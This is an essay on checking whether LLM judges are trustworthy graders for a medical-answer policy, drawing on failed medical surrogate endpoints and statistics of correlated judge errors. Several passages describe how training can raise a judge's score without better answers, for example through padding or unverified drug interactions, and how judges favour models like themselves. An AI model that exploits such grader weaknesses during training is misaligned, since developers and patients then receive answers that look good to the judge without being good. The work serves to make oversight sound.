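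This method seems well suited to graders, because a developer could run the judge and the reference on both ordinary questions and questions designed to provoke violations, then estimate both error rates without human labels. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tried the method on two ordinary machine-learning classifiers for breast tumours. Three of the four estimated error rates were within about three percentage points of the actual rates, but the fourth was estimated at 31% when the actual rate was 21%.

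But the method depends on two assumptions. Each test must have the same error rates in both populations, which is doubtful if provocative questions are also harder to grade. More importantly, the tests' errors must be independent among patients with the same true condition. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that this assumption often fails because the tests measure the same biomarker, or because severe cases are easier for all of them to detect. If two graders made identical mistakes, they would never disagree, and the method would estimate both their error rates as zero.

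Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 patients taking five tests, a thousand times for each pattern of shared error. Wrongly assuming that the tests' errors were independent biased the estimates. Treating one test as a perfect reference made the others' specificity look at least ten percentage points too low, because their correct detections of cases the reference had missed counted as false alarms. Keddie and colleagues recommend models that allow for shared errors even when researchers are unsure there are any. But with two graders and no human labels, all six available numbers are needed to estimate six other unknowns, so none are left to estimate how much error the graders share.

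### How often models make the same mistakes

The independence assumption fits language models poorly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used data from two public leaderboards to compare pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company.

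Kim and colleagues also studied the use of one model's answers as the answer key. Any mistake that a graded model shares with this reference model counts as correct, so the key overstates the accuracy of weaker models, especially related ones. It understates the accuracy of stronger models because it marks their correct answers wrong wherever the reference model made a mistake. A policy that becomes better than its reference judge could therefore get too little credit for the improvement.

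Earlier research found that judges favour their own outputs, so many developers use a different model as the judge. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is enough to prevent this bias. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions, once as multiple choice and once requiring a written answer. They used the multiple-choice results to measure how accurate each model was and how similar its mistakes were to those of each of nine judges. The judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key.

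All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some correlation is expected, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, wrongly ranked its small relative Qwen2.5-7B above Llama-3.1-70B. It marked 71% of the small Qwen model's answers and 67% of the Llama model's as correct, but on the multiple-choice version the two had scored 41% and 51%.

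Better models make fewer errors than these older ones, but a larger proportion of their errors are shared. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adjusting for how difficult smaller models found each pair hardly changed the correlation among the frontier judges.

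The figures are more encouraging for chains that pair a small judge with a large reference, as most do. The errors of frontier judges and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. I wouldn't rely on this figure too heavily, because the small models were right about two thirds of the time on a task where guessing is right half the time. If a cheap judge is accurate enough to use, its errors will probably be more correlated with those of its reference.

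When two graders tend to err together, Obradović's method can use this to narrow the range of possible error rates. His "tendency to wrongly agree" assumption is that when the reference is wrong, the new test is wrong in the same way at least half the time. In the notation above, $x$ can then be at most $r/2$. With $r = 0.10$ and $d = 0.08$, the judge's error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 18% without the assumption. The assumption raises the lower end to 8% and leaves the upper end at 18%.

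In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) detect some shared errors without labels. They give two models a pair of statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must have made a shared mistake. For a rubric, the developer could ask whether an answer warns about bleeding and, separately, whether it fails to. The check gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. In the paper's tests, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false statements that both models accepted.

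### Whether a panel helps

A natural remedy is to use several reference judges from different companies. Survey statisticians have a formula for how much this buys. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

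The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the human majority, which may not always be an error because some items are ambiguous. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Kohli also tried Dawid-Skene, a latent-class method for combining several graders, which was right on 70.7% of items, slightly fewer than a simple vote.

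Choosing judges from different developers does surprisingly little to make their errors independent. Kohli found error correlations of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.40 among three Gemini models and 0.42 among frontier judges from different providers. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, so a three-company panel like Scale AI's may amount to fewer than two.

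Gorbett and colleagues did find a clear drop in correlation across families, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. Yet the share of false statements that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activations it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Their formula explains why. If two graders wrongly accept false statements at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, both do so at a rate of

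$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If a grader and its reference each have a 20% error rate, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the less correlated reference has a 25% error rate, joint errors rise to 9.5%. A developer should therefore choose a reference mainly for its measured accuracy on human labels, and treat a different brand as a small bonus.

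Mixing strong and weak judges seems more likely to add independent information. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier judges, the effective number of votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. Majority-vote accuracy on the 400 pairs rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three-company panel alone reached 93.3%. The mixed panel was the most accurate on a set of safety comparisons, at 71.3%. The effective number of votes measures how much the average vote would vary, and does not by itself predict which panel will be right most often.

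Shared errors also affect significance tests. If ten judges grade 100 pairs, their 1,000 votes are not 1,000 independent observations. In one category, Hossain and colleagues found that treating the votes as independent produced a significant difference in 28% of resampled comparisons where a test that counted each pair once did not. Counting pairs instead of votes avoids this mistake and requires no extra data.

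Asking the same judge repeatedly is even less of a substitute for a second opinion, because repetition averages out random errors but not consistent ones. The smallest model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) accepted 78.6% of wrong answers on one benchmark, and a majority vote over many of its judgments would accept even more.

### Agreement on the comparison that matters

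Even with a perfect reference, a correlation across a whole test set can be misleading. In *best-of-n* selection, which developers often use, a policy writes several answers to one prompt and the developers keep the one the judge scores highest. The judge then has to distinguish between answers to the same prompt. A correlation calculated over all prompts also increases when the judge gives higher scores to prompts that get better answers overall, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to one prompt.

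*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared overall agreement with agreement within prompts, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with stored reference scores, which are also only proxies for quality. The overall correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but the correlation within prompts was 0.27. About three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores was between prompts.

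The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties. To measure how this affected selection, Landesberg calculated *recovery*, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge's selections achieved. If random choice gives an average quality of 0.70 and perfect choice 0.80, a judge whose selections average 0.72 has a recovery of 20%. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%.

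In one test on 7,000 matched pairs, having the judge compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each separately, cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates recovery under either method, and the task was easier because it had two candidates instead of four. In stricter tests with four candidates and a fixed computing budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer, so a developer can't assume the gain will carry over.

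Recalibrating the scores does not solve the problem either. Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores with order-preserving functions, which improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed recovery, because such functions cannot change which answer comes first except by creating ties.

The choice of test answers can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test set, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four. The reinforcement learning described earlier also depends on differences between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg did not test training with a judge, but a developer who plans to use one for it should at least measure agreement within prompts, on answers about as similar to each other as those the policy will produce.

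## How trusted medical surrogates failed

A judge that grades the current policy's answers accurately can still mislead a developer about the next change to the policy. The same thing has happened in medicine, with surrogates that correlated well with the outcome. In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets gave four reasons why a treatment's effect on a surrogate may not match its effect on the outcome:

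- The surrogate is not on the causal path to the outcome. The two go together because something else causes both.
- Several paths lead to the outcome, and the treatment affects only the one that runs through the surrogate.
- The treatment works through a path that the surrogate misses or barely registers.
- The treatment also acts on the outcome directly, in a way that has nothing to do with the disease process.

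These four reasons are much harder to tell apart in patients than in a diagram. In two of the three cases below, researchers never established exactly why the treatment did harm, and more than one reason may apply.

### Heart drugs that caused deaths directly

People who have survived a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, report that increases in these beats are associated with a fourfold higher death rate. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats very effectively, and US regulators had approved both for serious arrhythmias. Doctors prescribed them more and more in the 1980s, and many believed that suppressing arrhythmias would prevent deaths. Beta-blockers, another kind of heart drug, reduced deaths after a heart attack,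 but *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary of the trial, notes that it was unclear whether they did so by suppressing arrhythmias.

CAST began enrolling patients in 1987 to settle the question. The patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) until one cut the extra beats by at least 80%. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase and 1,727 of them (75%) had responded. The investigators then randomly assigned the responders to either the drug that had worked or a matching placebo. Everyone in the treatment group had therefore already shown a large improvement on the surrogate.

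After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking placebo (3.0%). The trial's monitoring board recommended stopping both drugs in April 1989. After all late reports were in, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

The surrogate did correlate with survival. In CAST and its sequel, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower risk of arrhythmic death than those whose extra beats were hard to suppress. Adjusting for differences in age and heart disease only reduced this to 34%. Patients who responded to a drug were already at lower risk, but continuing to take it increased their risk.

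The investigators could not say how the drugs killed people. Deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia rose from 16 to 43, and those from other heart problems rose from 5 to 17, so a direct effect on the heart seems likely. Cardiologists already knew that these drugs could make arrhythmias worse. *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* surveyed 118 university cardiologists, and 98% of the 65 who replied had seen antiarrhythmic drugs do this to their patients.

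Pooling the earlier trials would have exposed the problem sooner. Chalmers (2015) notes that systematic reviews from the late 1980s already showed that antiarrhythmic drugs were likely to be lethal, even without the data from an unpublished trial of a similar drug, lorcainide. Teo, Yusuf and Furberg (1993) later pooled the trials again and found higher mortality with class I drugs, which include all three CAST drugs. CAST's pilot study was too small to reveal the danger. It divided 500 patients between four drugs and a placebo, or about 100 per group if the groups were equal. At the death rates later seen in CAST, groups of that size would have had about eight deaths on a drug and three on placebo, a difference that is easy to put down to chance.

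The investigators' confidence in the drugs also affected the design of CAST. They planned a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. The monitoring board added a boundary for harm before it had seen any results, although according to DeMets and Friedman it didn't expect to need it. The first phase also had no placebo group, so nobody could tell whether the drugs were killing patients in the first few weeks. When the trial continued with moricizine alone, the investigators randomised the first two weeks as well. Moricizine had looked slightly better than placebo until then, but in those two weeks 17 patients taking it died suddenly, compared with 3 on placebo.

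A developer can make the same mistake by asking physicians to compare only the answers that pass an automatic filter. If training makes the policy produce dangerous answers more often and the filter removes them, the comparison will not include the harm. Physicians need to see a random sample of everything the policy wrote.

### The surrogate paradox

In CAST, the drugs improved the surrogate, and patients with better surrogate values tended to have better outcomes, yet the drugs made outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. An example with invented numbers shows how direct harm can produce it.

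| | Arrhythmia suppressed | Mortality if suppressed | Mortality if not | Overall mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 40% | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| Treated | 80% | 9% | 14% | 10% |

The drug doubles the share of patients whose arrhythmia is suppressed, but its direct harm adds four percentage points to mortality whether or not it suppresses the arrhythmia. Overall mortality is

$$0.4(5\%) + 0.6(10\%) = 8\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8(9\%) + 0.2(14\%) = 10\%.$$

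If the drug did nothing except suppress arrhythmias, mortality would fall to 6%. Someone who knew only the untreated death rates and the drug's effect on arrhythmias would expect it to save two lives per 100 patients, but two more patients per 100 die with the drug than without it. Even if a drug with the same direct harm suppressed every arrhythmia, 9% of patients would die, which is still more than with no treatment.

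In both the treated and untreated groups, patients with suppressed arrhythmias have mortality five percentage points lower than the others, so a study of either group alone would make the surrogate look good. To find the harm, we have to compare treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate result, which is the comparison the Prentice criterion is based on. Among patients with suppressed arrhythmias, 9% of those treated die, compared with 5% of those untreated.

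As an example with graders, suppose a training run makes the medical policy cover more of the points in its rubrics. It also makes the policy more likely to recommend a dose without asking about kidney disease, and no rubric has a criterion for that. Within each version of the policy, answers with higher scores are better. The average score rises from the old version to the new one, but an answer from the new version is more dangerous than an equally scored answer from the old one.

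The paradox can also arise without any direct harm. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, discuss a hypothetical drug that affects survival only by suppressing arrhythmias. There are two kinds of patient, and doctors cannot tell them apart:

| Share of patients | Suppressed without drug | Suppressed with drug | Survival if suppressed | Survival if not |
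|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 79% | 98% | 0% |
| 70% | 2% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

In most patients, the drug almost always suppresses arrhythmias, but suppression hardly affects their survival. The other patients' survival depends heavily on suppression, and the drug makes it less likely. Overall, the share of patients with suppressed arrhythmias rises from 31% to 93%, while survival falls from 97.4% to 92.5%. On average, the surrogate improves survival and the drug improves the surrogate, but these two effects occur mostly in different patients.

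Similarly, a training run could greatly improve the scores of routine answers while slightly lowering the scores of answers to emergencies. Developers have an advantage over the doctors in this example because they can often identify the important group in advance and report its scores separately. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar remedy for trials, estimating the risk of a paradox separately for different kinds of patient, but this only works if someone has recorded the characteristic that matters.

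### Deaths that the surrogate could not prevent

A surrogate can mislead even when a drug is harmless and works as intended. Of the 26 deaths and cardiac arrests in CAST's placebo group, 16 were due to arrhythmia and ten had other causes, such as heart failure. A perfect antiarrhythmic drug could therefore have prevented at most 62% of these events, and one that prevented half of the arrhythmic events would have reduced the total by 31%.

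This is Fleming and DeMets's second cause, in which the treatment affects only one of several paths to the outcome. It usually makes a benefit look bigger than it is, but does not turn it into a harm. That still matters, because a small benefit may not justify a treatment's price or side effects.

Suppose physicians mark down the medical policy's answers for missing facts and for confusing explanations, but the rubric covers only the facts. Training the policy to supply every missing fact might raise its average score from 0.6 to 0.9. Physicians would like the new answers better, but by less than we'd expect from the score, because the explanations would be as confusing as before. Asking physicians why they marked down a sample of answers would show how much of their dissatisfaction comes from problems the rubric doesn't cover.

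### Denser bones that still broke

Osteoporosis makes bones thinner and more likely to break, and a scan can measure bone density long before a fracture. Most treatments available in the 1980s only slowed bone loss, but sodium fluoride added new bone, especially in the spine. This raised "great hope", as Lindsay (1990) writes in *Fluoride and Bone*. The reasoning was that fracture risk rises as bone mass falls, so restoring bone mass ought to reduce the risk.

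But there were reasons for doubt. Fluoride becomes part of the mineral crystals in bone and changes their size and structure, and the new bone can be disorganised. Almost no well-controlled trials had counted fractures, and in the early 1980s the US National Institutes of Health asked researchers to run some.

One of the resulting trials randomly assigned 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and earlier spinal fractures to take 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo for four years. Both groups took calcium. Median bone density in the lower spine rose by 35% in the fluoride group compared with placebo, a very large improvement in the surrogate. But the fluoride group had 163 new spinal fractures and the placebo group had 136, a difference that could be due to chance. The fluoride group also had three times as many fractures elsewhere in the body, 72 against 24, which is very unlikely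 to be due to chance. Only 135 of the women completed the trial. Many of the fractures outside the spine were incomplete breaks, but Lindsay notes that complete ones were also twice as common with fluoride.

This case fits Fleming and DeMets's third cause. A density scan measures how much mineral a bone contains, but fluoride also changed how well the bone was built. The one clue in the scans was that density fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mostly of hard outer bone. A scan of the spine alone would have missed this. Tests of the new bone's strength would have been a more direct check, and the decisive check was a trial that counted fractures.

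Other fluoride trials gave slightly more mixed results, but they didn't show that bone density was a reliable surrogate for this drug. A French trial of a lower dose found some evidence of fewer spinal fractures in one analysis but not in another. Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000) pooled the trials in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* and found denser spines but no reduction in spinal fractures. Higher doses increased the risk of fractures outside the spine. The FDA now accepts bone density as evidence for an osteoporosis drug in men only after the drug has prevented fractures in women, a rule that would have stopped fluoride.

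Suppose an AI grader's rubric gives points for naming drug interactions, and training doubles the number the model names. If half of the added interactions are wrong and the grader checks only that the answer mentions some, the score will rise while the answers get worse. A larger reference grader that applies the criterion the same way would agree with the score. The developer needs to check the quality of the answers, for example by having a pharmacist verify each interaction in a small sample.

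A surrogate can also miss a benefit. Fleming and DeMets describe trials of interferon gamma in chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder in which immune cells can't kill certain bacteria. Researchers expected the drug to work by restoring this ability. It had no measurable effect on bacterial killing, but it greatly reduced serious infections. If the researchers had measured only the surrogate, they would have abandoned an effective drug. A developer might likewise reject a training run that makes the policy better at admitting uncertainty, because no rubric rewards that improvement.

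### Good cholesterol and a bad drug

People with more HDL cholesterol, often called "good cholesterol", have less heart disease. The drug torcetrapib raised HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. According to American Medical News (2007), trials published in November 2006 found increases of up to 54%. Patients tolerated it well, though some had a small rise in blood pressure.

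By then its maker, Pfizer, was already running ILLUMINATE, a trial with 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. Everyone took atorvastatin, which lowers LDL or "bad" cholesterol, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen 72% from its starting level and LDL had fallen 25%. Both changes looked excellent, but the risk of death was 58% higher than with atorvastatin alone, and the risk of a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, was 25% higher. Pfizer stopped the trial on 2 December 2006, less than a month after the encouraging results had appeared.

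Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) describes researchers' two main explanations. Either torcetrapib had a harmful side effect unrelated to HDL, or raising HDL in this way was itself harmful, perhaps because the resulting HDL didn't work properly. In the first case, the drug would have caused harm directly, as in CAST.

There is good evidence of a side effect. Systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 mm Hg, and levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, also rose. Deaths were more common among patients with larger changes in potassium or bicarbonate, which is consistent with an effect of the hormone, although researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results. Blood pressure alone is a poor explanation for the deaths, because patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose blood pressure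 rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). Deaths from causes other than heart disease also increased.

Raising HDL so much also appeared to do little good, which a side effect doesn't explain. *Effect of torcetrapib on the progression of coronary atherosclerosis* (Nissen, Tardif and Nicholls, 2007) used ultrasound to measure fatty deposits inside the arteries of 1,188 patients with heart disease. Torcetrapib raised HDL by 61% but did not significantly slow the growth of the deposits. The drug's other effects could have cancelled out a benefit, so this result alone doesn't show that HDL is irrelevant. But two later drugs of the same class, dalcetrapib and evacetrapib, also raised HDL substantially and did not reduce cardiovascular events. Fleming and DeMets's first cause of failure therefore probably applies here, with HDL more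 a sign of low risk than a cause of it, at least when a drug of this class raises it.

Doctors could have learned from the ultrasound study that improving the surrogate wasn't bringing the expected benefit, but its results came out only after Pfizer had stopped ILLUMINATE, as Rader recounts in an editorial. The rise in blood pressure was an earlier warning because it showed that torcetrapib did something besides changing cholesterol, but only a trial that counted deaths could show that the drug would kill people. Pfizer ran such a trial before selling the drug, whereas doctors were already prescribing encainide and flecainide when CAST began.

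In a sense, the first cause applies to every judge, because a judge's score is never on the path to the final outcome. For the score to be a good surrogate, the features of an answer that raise it must also make physicians approve of the answer. Suppose that careful answers in the existing data tend to be longer, so both the judge's scores and the physicians' ratings rise with length. If physicians care only about carefulness and the judge responds to length, training that pads every answer will raise the score without improving the answers. The developer could detect this by having the judge and physicians grade pairs of answers that differ only in padding.

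### Why HIV viral load held up

Other surrogates have been reliable for decades. One of the best is HIV viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood. HIV destroys immune cells called CD4 cells, and patients become seriously ill when too few are left. Antiretroviral drugs stop the virus from multiplying, so viral load measures both what the drugs are meant to change and what causes the disease. Since the late 1990s, the FDA has accepted lasting suppression of the virus as grounds for ordinary approval.

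The number of CD4 cells was a less reliable surrogate, even though it is on the same path. The Concorde trial, published in 1994, compared starting the drug zidovudine immediately with waiting for symptoms in 1,749 people with HIV who felt well. Those who started immediately had higher CD4 counts, but after three years their survival was no better. One reason is that the virus becomes resistant when patients take zidovudine alone, so the benefit fades. Combinations of drugs suppress the virus for much longer, and deaths from AIDS fell sharply after doctors began using them. This is why the FDA asks for evidence that the virus stays suppressed, usually for about a year.

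The evidence also came from several classes of drug, which attack the virus at different stages, so it did not depend on one molecule's peculiarities. Some of the drugs' side effects are serious, but the benefit was far larger than the harm for people whose disease would otherwise kill them. In CAST, by contrast, the patients had few symptoms and 97% of those on placebo survived the first ten months, so even a modest direct harm could outweigh any benefit from the drugs being tested. Researchers monitor the side effects of HIV drugs separately, because liver damage from a drug does not show up in viral load.

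Some automated checks, like viral load, measure part of the outcome directly. For example, if users need a program that doesn't crash, a developer can run it to see whether it does. An AI judge's score is less direct, so the judge's developer should have physicians check both high-scoring and low-scoring answers for dangerous advice.

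## Testing whether the judge captures the whole effect of a change

A developer who has physicians' ratings of answers from before and after a change can look for harm like that in CAST by comparing the ratings of answers that the judge scored equally. If the new version's answers have lower ratings, the change had an effect that the judge's scores don't capture.

### Prentice's conditions

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Nobody can check this directly without already knowing the answer, so he derived conditions that researchers can check in data containing both. Let $W$ be 0 for answers from before the change and 1 for answers from after it, $S$ the judge's score, $Y$ the physicians' rating, and $f$ a probability distribution.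 Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, list four conditions:

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The change affects the ratings | $f(Y \mid W) \neq f(Y)$ |
| The change affects the scores | $f(S \mid W) \neq f(S)$ |
| The score predicts the rating | $f(Y \mid S) \neq f(Y)$ |
| Given the score, the version tells us nothing more about the rating | $f(Y \mid S, W) = f(Y \mid S)$ |

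The last condition is the Prentice criterion, essentially what Persson and colleagues call surrogacy, and it does most of the work. When it holds, the average rating of each version is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid W=w] = \sum_s \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s]\; P(S=s \mid W=w),$$

so a change can affect the ratings only by altering how many answers get each score. If the scores stay the same, so do the ratings.

Like the FDA, Prentice tied a surrogate to particular treatments. His main example shows that the criterion is hard to meet even for a particular treatment. Researchers wanted to evaluate breast cancer screening by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrow enough that women with it are equally likely to die whether or not they were screened.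 Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

A developer who reduces a rubric score to pass or fail can miss part of a change's effect. If the pass mark is low, a change that turns adequate answers into excellent ones improves the ratings without altering the pass rate. A change can also raise the ratings of failing answers without making them pass, if the pass mark is high. Keeping the full score captures some of these improvements.

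Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that met his standard. He later wrote that an early surrogate conveys direct information about a later outcome "only in very special circumstances" (quoted in Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2004, *Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm*).

### Running the test

Suppose physicians mark each answer acceptable or unacceptable. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, give a two-step test for outcomes of this kind. The developer first groups the answers by score and checks whether the difference between versions varies from group to group. If it does, the version matters at some scores at least, and the criterion fails. If it doesn't, the developer fits a model with the same difference at every score,

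$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = h(S) + \beta_S W,$$

and tests whether $\beta_S$ is zero. Here $h(S)$ describes how acceptability depends on the score, and $\beta_S$ is the effect of the change that remains after allowing for the score. Skipping the first step is risky, because a benefit at low scores and a harm at high scores can cancel in $\beta_S$. The analysis should also allow for the fact that both versions answered the same questions.

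Freedman and colleagues applied the test to a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 men. Over an average of 7.4 years, 8.8% of the placebo group and 6.9% of the drug group had a heart attack or died of heart disease. The drug's effect on the log-odds scale was −0.26 (standard error 0.12), which is statistically significant. Adjusting for cholesterol measured after one year reduced the effect to −0.13 (standard error 0.13), which is no longer significant, so the data were consistent with the Prentice criterion.

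This is a weak conclusion, as Freedman and colleagues acknowledge. Half of the effect remained after the adjustment, and the trial was too small to distinguish that half from zero. Likewise, a developer who hopes to find no remaining effect is more likely to get that result with fewer ratings.

Researchers nevertheless report such results as passes. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, an analysis of a trial, found no significant remaining effect of treatment (all P values were above 0.10) and concluded that the criterion was satisfied. Buyse and Molenberghs are more careful with a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 patients with a disease of the retina. They asked whether loss of vision at six months could stand in for a greater loss at one year. The drug multiplied the odds of the one-year loss by 1.93. After adjustment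 for the six-month result, the odds ratio was 1.44 (P = 0.34). The surrogate passed, although more than half of the harm remained on the log scale.

A better approach is to require evidence that any remaining effect is small. Before collecting the ratings, the developer decides how large a remaining effect to tolerate, say two percentage points in the share of acceptable answers. The judge passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the remaining effect is within that limit. If physicians accept about 65% of answers, this takes roughly 4,400 ratings per version even when the estimated remaining effect is zero. The number falls if the judge's scores account for much of the variation in the ratings.

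### The proportion explained

Freedman and colleagues also proposed measuring how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for. If $\beta$ is the effect of the treatment without adjustment and $\beta_S$ the effect after adjusting for the surrogate, the *proportion explained* is

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}.$$

For cholesterol, the proportion of the treatment effect explained by the surrogate was $1 - 0.131/0.261 = 0.50$, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 5.91. For the eye trial it was 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35. Both intervals are too wide to be much help in deciding whether to trust the surrogate.

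The intervals are wide because the effect on the outcome is in the denominator, and trials rarely measure it precisely. Freedman and colleagues calculated how large that effect must be when the surrogate explains all of it. The effect must be at least four times its standard error to give about a 90% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of it. Even an effect of eight standard errors gives at best a 73% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least three quarters.

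Developers can collect more data than most drug trials do, but physicians' ratings are expensive. If a change raises the share of acceptable answers from 60% to 65%, developers need about 3,000 ratings per version for the effect to be four times its standard error. For a rise from 63% to 65%, they need over 18,000.

More data would not make the measure a true proportion, however. In a linear model, let $\alpha$ be the effect of the change on the score, and $\gamma$ the amount by which ratings rise with each point of score among answers from the same version. The effect on ratings is then $\beta = \gamma\alpha + \beta_S$, which gives

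$$PE = \frac{\gamma\alpha}{\beta}.$$

The proportion explained is the gain we would predict from the scores divided by the gain that occurred. Suppose a training run raises the average score by 0.10 and $\gamma$ is 0.8, so we expect ratings to rise by 0.08. If ratings rise by only 0.04, the proportion explained is 2, because an effect that the judge missed has cancelled half of the expected gain. If ratings fall by 0.02, the proportion is −4. A value above 1 is a warning, but someone who reads it as a percentage might mistake it for an excellent result.

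Such values occur in practice. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gives estimates of 1.34 for a surrogate in ovarian cancer and −0.94 for one in schizophrenia. The estimate for a surrogate in colorectal cancer was 0.51, with an interval from −4.97 to 5.99. The result also depends on the scale. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a surrogate explains 50% of an effect measured in log odds and 73% of the same effect measured in excess odds.

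I would report the predicted and actual gains separately, each with its confidence interval. "We expected 0.08 and got 0.04" is clearer than "the judge explained 200% of the effect", and it stays meaningful when the actual gain is close to zero.

Random noise in the surrogate also lowers the proportion explained. One cholesterol measurement is an imperfect guide to a person's usual level, so adjusting for it removes too little of the drug's effect. Some AI judges are noisy too, and give the same answer different scores on different runs. Averaging the scores from several runs reduces this problem, provided the developer also averages them when using the judge.

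### Equal scores from different questions

Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups comparable overall, but treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate result may not be comparable, because the treatment helped determine who got that result.

The hypothetical drug discussed by Yin and colleagues, which affects survival only by suppressing arrhythmias, is a good illustration. We might expect it to meet the Prentice criterion easily. But from their figures we can work out how many patients survive in each group:

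| | Survival without drug | Survival with drug |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia suppressed | 98% | 99% |
| Arrhythmia not suppressed | 97% | 10% |

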